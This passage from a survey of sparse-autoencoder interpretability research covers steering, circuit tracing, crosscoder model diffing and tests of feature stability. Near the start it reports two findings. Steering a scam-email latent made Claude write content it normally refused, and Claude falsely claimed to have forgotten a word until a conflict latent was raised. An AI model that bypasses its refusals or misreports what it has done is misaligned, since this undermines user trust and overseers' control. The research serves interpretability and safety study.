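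Another latent responded to errors in computer code. It was active on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not on the same typing error in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and to invalid inputs.

Templeton and colleagues tested such latents by steering, holding a latent at a chosen value while the model wrote. Setting the bridge latent to ten times its normal maximum made Claude describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Raising the code error latent made Claude invent an error message for correct code. Setting it strongly negative made Claude predict the output that faulty code would have given without the mistake. Steering with a latent for addition made Claude claim that a function multiplying 1 by 2 would return 3.

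The researchers also found latents related to safety, including ones for deception, flattery, secrecy, biological weapons and security flaws in code. Steering with a latent for scam emails made Claude write one, which it normally refused to do. In another test, they asked Claude to forget a word. Claude could not do this but normally replied that it had. Raising a latent for inner conflict to twice its maximum activation made Claude reveal the word and explain that it could not forget it.

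These experiments show that the latents can influence Claude's output, but most of the experiments set them to values far above any that occur naturally. Turning off latents that are active at ordinary values is a better test of what the model normally uses. For the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", the five latents with the largest effects represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. Several of these were only weakly active, and the California latent ranked 97th by strength. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they chose this example partly because it worked well.

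The researchers say they found many latents that might be useful for safety, but did not show that any are. A latent for deception may be active because Claude is reading about lies, so its existence does not show that Claude is lying.

The dictionaries were also far from complete. Claude could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60 per cent of them. Whether a concept had its own latent depended largely on how often it appeared in the training data. They estimated that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents. Finding every feature in every layer with their method would take much more computation than it took to train Claude. They also said they had no direct measure of success, because reconstruction and sparsity are only proxies for interpretability.

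### Open collections

Few researchers can afford to train large SAEs, so collections of pretrained SAEs made the method much more widely available. In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of JumpReLU SAEs for all layers of its Gemma 2 models. Gemma Scope 2, LlamaScope and Qwen-Scope later covered more model families.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained another collection of SAEs at the Chinese company Alibaba. It covers every layer of the two smaller Qwen3 chat models, which have 1.7 and 4 billion weights, and the first nine layers of the 8-billion-weight model. When they described the collection, they planned to publish it in the following months.

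In their results, SAE quality varied considerably within one model. In the 1.7-billion-weight model, reconstructions of the residual stream and MLP outputs generally preserved the model's predictions better than reconstructions of attention outputs. The residual stream and MLP SAEs worked well in the first two layers and much worse in the next few, then gradually improved in later layers. Raising L0 from 80 to 160 had little effect on the explained variance but generally improved the model's predictions. On attention outputs, dictionaries of 65,000 latents gave less stable results than dictionaries of 16,000.

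### Masking and random noise

Some researchers have also revived constraints from denoising and variational autoencoders. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) replaced a random 30 per cent of the tokens in the training text with "..." before passing it to the language model, then trained Matryoshka SAEs with BatchTopK on the resulting activations.

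The SAE reconstructs the activations of the altered text, so unlike a denoising autoencoder, it does not have to recover the original. Masking changes which features occur together. If two features almost always appear in the same passages, a single latent can represent both, and breaking up the passages reduces the benefit of doing so.

With 20 active latents, a score for avoiding absorption rose from 86.1 to 88.5 on Pythia-160M and from 90.8 to 94.6 on Gemma 2 2B. The explained variance fell from 72.2 to 71.3 per cent on Pythia and hardly changed on Gemma. Masking half the tokens raised the score on Pythia further, to 89.6, but reduced the explained variance to 69.5 per cent. With more active latents, the benefits were less consistent. On Gemma with 80 active latents, the score fell from 99.0 to 97.3.

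Variational SAEs add random noise to the latents, as a VAE does. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examines the effect of adding this noise before the step that selects the active latents. With TopK and BatchTopK, noise can change which latents are active but not how many. With JumpReLU, it also changed the number of active latents (L0). At the two highest noise levels, L0 fell to 122 and 203, below the target of 256, because the noise pushed latents below their thresholds faster than training could lower the thresholds. At another noise level, L0 was 30 per cent above the target.

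These changes in L0 made the JumpReLU SAEs hard to compare, because an SAE with 122 active latents reconstructs worse than one with 270, whichever latents it keeps. Among those with 240 to 320 active latents, reconstruction quality did not depend on how consistently the same latents were selected. The noise mainly disrupted the learned thresholds, a problem that TopK avoids by fixing the number of active latents.

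## Tracing computations through learned features, from 2024

An SAE describes the state of a network at one point. SAEs can show that one latent is active before an MLP and another after it, but not whether the first helped activate the second. From 2024, researchers tried to trace these connections to find circuits, the small sets of connected components that produce a particular behaviour.

### Estimating the effect of each latent

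Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer in Pythia-70M. They kept the SAEs' reconstruction errors as separate terms, so the latents and errors add up to the model's exact activations.

One test of the method used subject-verb agreement. The model should continue "The teacher" with "is" and "The teachers" with "are". Let m be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The effect of a latent is the change in m when the input is "The teacher" but the latent is set to a′, its value on "The teachers", instead of a, its value on "The teacher".

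Measuring this exactly takes a separate run for every latent. Back-propagation gives all the slopes at once, which allows a cheaper estimate:

effect ≈ (∂m/∂a) × (a′ − a)

The estimate fails if the slope changes between a and a′. Suppose m = max(0, a − 1) and the latent rises from 0 to 3. The true effect is 2, but the estimate is zero because the slope at 0 is zero. Marks and colleagues therefore averaged the slope over ten points between the two values. In this example, the slope is 1 at seven of the points and 0 at the other three, so the estimate becomes 0.7 × 3 = 2.1.

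Fewer than 100 latents and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance on verb agreement, while accounting for half of it took about 1,500 neurons. This comparison overstates the latents' advantage, because one error term can carry far more information than one neuron. Removing the error terms from the residual stream severely damaged performance.

### Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier

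Marks and colleagues then used such a circuit to repair a classifier. They trained it on Pythia-70M's activations to distinguish professors from nurses using their biographies, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. The classifier could therefore succeed by detecting gender, and nothing in the labels showed that this was wrong.

The classifier's circuit contained 67 latents. The researchers read the texts that activated each one and the tokens it promoted, judged 55 latents irrelevant to profession, and switched those off. They tested the edited classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, a gender figure of 50 per cent means that the classifier's answers no longer depend on gender, and the last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

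| Classifier | Profession correct (%) | Answer matches gender (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 latents switched off | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Then retrained on the original data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The same procedure was impossible with neurons because almost none were interpretable. Even when the researchers used the balanced labels to choose 55 neurons to remove, accuracy in predicting profession reached only 75.5 per cent. The repair still required a person to recognise which latents were about gender.

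### Transcoders

Effects measured this way hold only for the inputs tested. An MLP's neurons respond nonlinearly, so an earlier latent's influence on a later one depends on the rest of the text. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a latent for Polish surnames that helps activate a later latent on one input. That does not show whether English surnames would also activate the later latent, or whether Polish ones always do.

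A transcoder replaces an MLP with a wider network that uses a sparse code to predict the MLP's output from its input. It is trained with the same L1 penalty as an SAE, but the error term is ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² instead of ‖x − x̂‖², where x̂ is the trained network's output.

Between two transcoders, the residual stream simply adds things up. Latent i in an earlier layer adds its atom dᵢ, scaled by its activation zᵢ, and latent j in a later layer reads the total with its encoder weights eⱼ. The direct contribution of i to j is therefore

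zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Only the first factor depends on the text. A researcher can calculate the second from the weights without running the model. If it is 0.5, an activation of 4 always contributes 2. A researcher can also find which tokens activate a latent directly, also without running the model, by comparing eⱼ with the model's token vectors. For one latent in GPT-2 Small, the top matches were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski".

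Dunefsky and colleagues tested how much such connections reveal by trying to work out what randomly chosen latents do without reading any text that activates them. One latent received input from latents for semicolons at the current position, and from latents for surnames, years and an opening bracket at earlier positions. They guessed that it responded to semicolons in citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", then checked the texts that activated it and found that they were right.

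A rater who did not know which method each latent came from found 41 of 50 transcoder latents interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 SAE latents. Transcoders also matched or beat SAEs on the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, although the researchers had tuned the learning rate only for transcoders. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared the two on a model built so that its MLP outputs are sparse sums of known atoms, which an SAE's dictionary could in principle match. The transcoder still did better on every measure, including with BatchTopK and Matryoshka training.

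Paulo and colleagues (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a linear shortcut from the transcoder's input to its output, so the sparse code only has to reconstruct the part of the output that the shortcut doesn't. According to the summary in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025), transcoders had higher average interpretability scores than SAEs, with or without the shortcut. Plain transcoders sometimes had a larger reconstruction error, which the shortcut fixed.

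### Crosscoders: one code for several layers or models

SAEs trained separately on successive layers often learn the same feature, because it persists in the residual stream. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed the crosscoder, which computes one sparse code from all the layers and reconstructs each layer from it. Each latent has a separate atom for every layer, and the L1 penalty multiplies the latent's activation by the sum of its atoms' lengths.

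On an 18-layer model, a crosscoder had a lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of latents, but needed about twice as much computation to reach a given loss. Most of the crosscoder's latents were strongest in one layer and faded gradually in the layers around it. Their atoms also changed direction from layer to layer. Yun and colleagues' 2021 method could not represent this change because it used a single dictionary for all layers.

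Researchers can also train one crosscoder on two models at once. Lindsey and colleagues did this to compare Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, the version before fine-tuning turned it into an assistant. If a latent's atom is near zero in length in one model, the latent appears to belong only to the other. Of a million latents, between four and five thousand appeared exclusive to each model, and nearly all the rest had closely aligned atoms in both. This suggests that fine-tuning leaves most features in place. But the researchers could not immediately interpret most of the exclusive latents, and Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that such latents tend to be active often and on unrelated things.

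Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the L1 penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive in two ways:

- Complete shrinkage: suppose a feature has strength 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and shrinkage lowers each by up to 0.5. The contributions become 1.5 and 0, so the latent appears to exist only in the chat model.
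- Latent decoupling: one latent with two atoms of length 1 has the same penalty as two latents with one atom each. The crosscoder can therefore split a shared feature into a "chat-only" latent and a "base-only" one. Minder and colleagues found such pairs whose atoms pointed in exactly the same direction.

One test of whether a latent is specific to the chat model rescales the latent's contribution to fit the base model's activations as well as possible. If the best scale is close to zero, the latent is chat-specific. In a crosscoder trained with an L1 penalty on Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 latents that had appeared to be chat-only failed the test. In a crosscoder trained with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents and does not penalise the length of atoms, most chat-only latents passed.

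The BatchTopK latents were also easier to interpret. Several responded to different reasons for refusing a request, one to false statements by the user, and one to personal questions. The personal-question latent had an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?" About 40 per cent of the chat-only latents were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

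Minder and colleagues then added latents' contributions to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. Using all the latents removed 78 per cent of the difference from the chat model's predictions over the first nine tokens they measured, but only 59 per cent over whole responses. For whole responses, the part the crosscoder failed to reconstruct mattered at least as much as the latents. The method also cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in new situations.

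### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) combined these ideas to trace how a model produces one output. They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A feature that would otherwise recur in successive layers can then appear once. In one comparison, the average path from prompt to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

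The procedure for one prompt is:

1. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder. This gives a replacement model, which is only approximate. For an 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's on half of a set of moderately difficult prompts.
2. Add an error node wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the real MLP output. The activations and output now match the original exactly for this prompt.
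3. Freeze attention. The method keeps the amount that each attention head takes from each earlier token at its original value. It also fixes the scaling factors that the model uses to normalise its activations.
4. Calculate the connections. Each is the earlier latent's activation times a fixed weight, as in Dunefsky and colleagues' formula, but now includes paths through the frozen attention. The connections into a latent add up to its total before the threshold.
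5. Prune the graph by keeping only the nodes and connections with the most influence on the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour.
6. Label the remaining latents and group similar ones by hand.
7. Change groups of latents in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

The last step is essential because an exact match on one prompt does not show that the two models work the same way. The error nodes would produce that match however poor the transcoder was.

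In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million latents. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". Claude might work out the state first, or it might have memorised the association between Dallas and Austin.

The graph showed a two-step route and a shortcut operating alongside it. In the two-step route, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas. The word "capital" activated latents that promote the name of some capital, and these combined with the Texas latents to promote "Austin".

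The researchers then set groups of latents to negative values in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but left the latents for naming a capital largely unchanged. Claude then named other state capitals. Suppressing the latents for naming a capital made Claude continue with something other than a capital.

In the strongest test, the researchers replaced the intermediate step, the state. They ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which latents represented California. When they suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California ones in the original prompt, Claude answered "Sacramento". General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce that answer, so this is good evidence that Claude uses the state to choose the capital.

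The same method produced evidence of planning in poems. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before Claude wrote the next line. Suppressing them there and activating a latent for "green" changed the predicted last word, while the same change at other tokens had no effect. The researchers found such latents in only about half of the poems they examined. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) later studied planning in Qwen-3 models, using a separate transcoder for each layer.

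Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for making such graphs of open models. Researchers at several other organisations have repeated and extended the work.

### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter" of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are all successes, and even these capture only a small part of what the model does.

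Frozen attention is one reason for the failures. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that Claude predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why Claude attended to that word. Similarly, in multiple-choice questions, the graph traces the answer "B" to option B but doesn't show why Claude chose that option.

Error nodes can hide the explanation too, because nothing in the graph explains them. When a request for malicious software was written in scrambled capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. The graphs also omit inactive latents, even though a model may answer a question because something has suppressed its latents for declining.

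The replacement model can also respond differently from the original to the same intervention. One layer after an intervention, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged considerably more over later layers. The interventions are therefore better evidence for broad steps, such as from Texas to Austin, than for individual connections.

### Reading a latent's function from the weights

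An attribution graph covers only one prompt. The weights between latents apply to every prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues found them hard to interpret. Because millions of latents share the residual stream, many pairs have large weights by chance even though they are never active together. Weighting each connection by how often both latents are active removes much of this interference, but can also hide cases where one latent prevents another from activating.

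In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) instead compared SAE latents directly with the model's weights. Encoder weights show which input tokens activate a latent, and atoms show which output tokens it promotes. They counted a latent as semantic if its top tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and its effect was concentrated on few tokens. By this test, about a quarter of the latents in Gemma 2 were semantic, though the figure depends on thresholds they chose. In Llama 3.1 8B, early latents mostly matched input tokens, while late latents mostly matched output tokens.

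They checked the results by switching latents off. Removing a semantic latent changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for a similar latent that had failed the test.

The same approach begins to cover attention. An attention head computes a query from the current token and a key from each earlier one, and takes most information from the tokens whose keys best match the query. Multiplying atoms by the next layer's query and key weights gives vectors qᵢ and kⱼ, and the match between latents i and j is

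sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ)/√d

where d is the number of dimensions the head uses. Some latents concentrated nearly all of their simulated attention on ten others. Removing one of these changed the head's attention by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a comparable latent. For latents that attracted attention from many others, the ratio was 9 to 37.

These tests used the text on which each latent was most active and covered only the next layer. The simulation also considers latents in pairs, although many are active at once on a real token. It can identify latents that direct attention, but it does not yet explain why a model attends back to "Sally" in a particular sentence.

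## Whether the features found are the network's own, 2024 to 2026

The claim that an SAE has found a language model's features can mean three things. It can mean that the latents are readable, so a person can describe what activates them, or that they are stable, so a second training run would find the same ones. The strongest version is that the model itself computes with them. A latent can have an accurate label and still appear in only one training run. Even a latent that appears in every run may reflect patterns in the text that the model never uses.

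The experiment that replaced Texas with California is good evidence for the strongest claim, but only for a few groups of latents in one model. The recovery theorems for sparse codes guarantee stability only when a fixed set of sparse features generated the data. From 2024, researchers tested the claims on many more SAEs, and most early results were unfavourable.

### Latents with gaps in them

Feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones, can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent in a Gemma Scope dictionary for tokens starting with lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with uppercase "L", which together still cover the letter. In absorption, the general latent fails to respond to some tokens it should cover, as when the latent for female words stopped responding to "Lily".

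Chanin and colleagues studied first letters because the right answer is known for every token. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 2B and looked for the SAE latent that best matched the probe. One latent responded to tokens starting with "s". Its F1 score, which combines how often a detector is right when it responds with how many of the true cases it finds, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not respond to "short", which activated a latent for that word instead.

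The atom of the "short" latent pointed only slightly in the probe's direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it added roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent. Switching it off damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other latent. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from its atom, switching it off no longer had a significant effect, so the "short" latent was supplying the information about spelling.

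Training for sparsity favors this arrangement. Let p and c be perpendicular unit vectors giving the directions of the general and specific features. The specific feature never occurs without the general one, so the possible inputs are p and p + c.

| Dictionary | Atoms | Latents for p | Latents for p + c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | p and c | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Absorbed | p and p + c | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

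Both dictionaries reconstruct both inputs perfectly. In the absorbed one, the first latent has encoder weights p − c, whose dot product with p + c is 1 − 1 = 0, so it stays off for that input. The input p + c therefore activates one latent instead of two, and its L1 penalty falls from 2 to 1, or to 1.41 if training keeps every atom at length 1.

Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption, even when partial, leaves the reconstruction perfect, and that the L1 penalty falls steadily as absorption increases. In a simulation with four features, a sparse autoencoder recovered all of them when they occurred independently, but when one feature occurred only alongside a more general one, it absorbed the general feature into the specific one.

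"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Its measure counts only cases where a single latent clearly takes over, so it probably misses many others. Matryoshka SAEs reduce the problem. Where it remains, it is a serious obstacle to using latents as detectors. For example, a latent that seems to respond to deception could fail to activate on some kinds of deception, and the passages that activate it most strongly would not reveal this.

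### Too few active latents

A badly chosen limit on the number of active latents can also make an SAE learn the wrong atoms. Suppose an SAE has two atoms but can use only one at a time. Its inputs contain feature A, feature B or both, equally often and always with strength 1, and the two features are perpendicular. With one atom for each feature, the SAE reconstructs A and B perfectly but misses half of every joint input, for an average squared error of 1/3. If the second atom instead points halfway between A and B, the SAE reconstructs A alone and joint inputs perfectly, and B alone with an error of 0.5, which lowers the average to 1/6. If the SAE can use two latents at once, separate atoms reconstruct every input perfectly.

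According to Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso showed in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) that a wrong limit makes the learned atoms overlap, and suggested using the overlap to choose a better limit. The right limit for a language model is unknown.

Some latents can also be broken down further. Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the atoms of a first one. Chanin and colleagues report that it split a latent for Einstein into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Leask and colleagues concluded in 2025 that SAEs do not find canonical units of analysis. The smaller parts are not obviously better candidates for such units, since they come from another SAE with its own size and sparsity.

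### Two runs on the same data

The most direct test of stability is to train the same SAE twice from different random weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) did this with TopK SAEs of about 33,000 latents on an MLP in Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

The latents of an SAE have no natural order, so the researchers matched the latents of the two runs one to one. They did this twice, once using the encoder weights and once using the atoms, each time choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both similarities were at least 0.7. By this standard, the two runs shared only 42 per cent of their latents. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the figure was 30 per cent.

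The share of unmatched latents fell only slowly as more runs were added. With nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical one still had no match in any of the other eight. Shared latents were easier to describe on average, but many unshared ones were readable too. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting when it was active, but the latent paired with it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. A single run therefore misses many readable latents, and a readable latent found in one run may not appear in another.

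Stability also depended on the SAE's design and training. SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more latents than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller L1 dictionaries on GPT-2 had found that more than 90 per cent of latents were shared. Larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, and that other ways are possible.

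Reconstruction error is a poor guide to stability, as it was for linear autoencoders. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference did, but only 2 per cent of its latents strictly matched the reference's, rising to 29 per cent after 50 million tokens.

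A 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and lie in low-dimensional subspaces that recur between runs. This resembles the linear autoencoder, where the data determine the subspace but not the axes within it. This makes the instability less worrying for reconstruction, but it still matters for interpretation, because people who interpret an SAE label individual axes.

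### Readable latents in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that random and trained transformers get similar automatic interpretability scores. Their paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, was first circulated as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on copies with random weights. In some copies, the random weights had the same mean and variance as the trained ones.

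A language model used each latent's automatically generated description to judge whether marked tokens in new passages activated that latent. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. A further control gave every occurrence of a token a fresh random vector, so that "cat" had a different vector each time. Scores then fell almost to chance. The test can therefore detect meaningless latents, but latents that merely follow the text also score highly. This may be because text is already sparse, since any particular word is usually absent, and a random network largely preserves this structure.

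Heap and colleagues found that in trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. In random models, most latents responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. The usual scores don't measure this effect of training.

Another weakness of average scores is that they count every latent equally. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of SAEs and found that the latents contributing most to the total activation were harder to interpret and more often near-duplicates of each other. In dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten most frequently active typically supplied 7.8 per cent of the total activation.

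### Tests with planted features

In a 2022 test by Sharkey and colleagues, SAEs recovered the features planted in artificial data, but the data had only twice as many features as dimensions. In February 2026, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct L0 target.

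In the first version, all features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK learned only 3 of the 3,200 features to a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. In the second version, some features were thousands of times as common as others, which is closer to real activations. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

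This is a hard test. Makhzani and Frey's guarantee for 20 equally strong features requires a coherence of at most 0.025, and no set of 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions can have a coherence below about 0.098. Real models have thousands of dimensions, which leaves more room between directions. But TopK succeeded in the first version, so recovery was possible there, and the other designs' failure was not visible in their explained variance.

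In September 2026, Plascencia reported an even worse result in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*. Plascencia planted 256 features in 64 dimensions and trained standard SAEs with an L1 penalty, 20 times in each of ten settings. None of the 200 runs recovered the whole dictionary. Counting only matches with a similarity of at least 0.95, the runs found 215 of a possible 51,200, or 0.42 per cent, although their reconstructions were nearly perfect. Doubling the training time in one setting made almost no difference.

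The codes in these runs were hardly sparse. Counting even tiny activations, they averaged 10 to 28 times the true density. In every setting, the average number of active latents exceeded the number of dimensions in the data, and that many latents can reconstruct almost anything. The study therefore shows that this recipe and these penalties fail, but it provides little evidence about SAEs that strictly limit the number of active latents. Plascencia also says that the result does not show that recovery is impossible.

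### Half-random SAEs on real models

On real models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with deliberately restricted ones. In one version, the atoms kept their random starting values while the rest of the SAE learned. In another, the encoder weights stayed random. In a third, the atoms could change, but their cosine similarity to their starting values had to stay at 0.8 or more.

On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, these baselines came close to fully trained SAEs. They explained 79 per cent of the variance, against 85 per cent for the fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on automatic interpretability, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts through latents. If an SAE with largely random atoms does this well, good scores cannot show that training has found the right atoms.

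The baselines are only partly random, though. An atom of length 1 that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still gain a component of 0.6 in a new direction, enough to capture a good deal of structure. The other two versions can adapt the half that is free to learn. The comparison is therefore a stronger objection to using the scores as evidence than to the atoms themselves.

### One direction that dominates the rest

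In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (November 2026) traced part of the instability to a few coordinates that, in many language models, take enormous values on certain tokens, often the first one. Attention heads attend to these tokens when there is nothing to retrieve. Because the values are so large, a single direction, the first principal component, can account for up to 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers.

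An SAE can represent this direction in many ways. To reconstruct (12, 0), it can use one atom at (1, 0) with an activation of 12. It can also use the atoms (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with an activation of 10, because their second coordinates cancel. The atoms (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with an activation of 7.5, give the same result. TopK allows all three sets equally as long as enough latents are available, so each training run can arrive at a different one.

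These latents also look more important than they are. Switching off one of the first pair changes the reconstruction from (12, 0) to (6, −8) or (6, 8), which adds a large error in an unrelated direction. When Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much switching them off damaged the model, these latents therefore filled the top of the list. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 top-ranked latents had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 expected among 50 chosen at random.

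Their remedy is to subtract the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred in another run from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. The L1 penalty, which researchers dropped in 2024 because of shrinkage, had also kept these latents stable, because it favours the single atom with an activation of 12 over the pair with a total of 20. Adding an L1 penalty to TopK in GPT-2 raised the share from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent.

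This explanation is convincing for the most important latents, but the latents that share out the dominant direction make up only about 1 per cent of the dictionary. Across all latents, only 44 to 68 per cent recurred between runs, with or without the remedy. Delisle and Tan also tested whether the corrected ranking finds latents that control behaviour. They tried to make a model switch from "is" to "are" when the subject changed, without reacting to other nouns, by changing five top latents. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, this never worked with the original ranking. When they left out the latents aligned with the dominant direction, it worked in 9, 32 and 4 per cent of cases respectively, and even stable latents often failed to control the behaviour.

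### Do larger dictionaries keep the same features?

Peng and colleagues gave a broader reply in October 2026. They assume that each activation vector is an exact sum of a few atomic features, at most K, whose directions are distinct enough to tell apart. If the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, no other dictionary can describe every input with fewer than K active latents. A dictionary with fewer atoms would need at least 2K active latents for some inputs.

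A real SAE is usually too small to hold every feature. Peng and colleagues proved that a well-trained SAE with the right sparsity still recovers the most common features, and that a larger one recovers more of them. Instability and splitting would then mainly affect features too rare for the dictionary's size. But the guarantee is weak. If feature frequency falls as the inverse square of rank, the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary size, so a dictionary 32 times as large would have fewer than six times as many guaranteed features. In their simulations, SAEs recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees.

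They tested the theory with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70 per cent of the atoms in a dictionary of 4,096 had a close match in all five larger dictionaries. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their atoms, while PCA runs on the same collections typically shared about 1 per cent of their directions.

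The theory also predicts that a general feature lost through splitting will return when the dictionary is large enough. The table covers the best latent for inputs starting with "a" in one of the models. It gives the percentage of inputs with each two-letter beginning that activated the latent.

| Latents in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100 | 96 | 88 | 99 |
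| 2,048 | 100 | 24 | 34 | 39 |
| 131,072 | 100 | 95 | 93 | 98 |

In the middle dictionary, separate latents had taken over "ab", "ap" and "as", and their atoms contained part of the direction for "a". The largest had both the general latent and the specific ones. But the larger dictionaries also had more active latents, and when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries the same number, the dip disappeared. The main cause may therefore have been too strict a limit on active latents, which fits the argument of *Sparse but Wrong* and suggests that some absorption is avoidable.

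These results weaken the view that larger dictionaries only cut features into smaller pieces. They are also compatible with much of the earlier evidence. The planted-feature tests recovered mainly common features, and Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries, which contain more rare features. But nearly all the criticisms concern the internal activations of models that process text token by token, which Peng and colleagues name as the next place to test their theory. Their experiments also support only the claim that some features are stable across dictionary sizes, since a direction that is common in the data can persist at every size whether or not the model computes with it.

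### Features that are not single directions

All these tests assume that a feature is a single direction that is either present or absent. Joshua Engels and colleagues challenged this assumption in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, which found that language models represent the days of the week in a circle. Monday is next to both Sunday and Tuesday, so a day's position on the circle is one feature that needs two dimensions.

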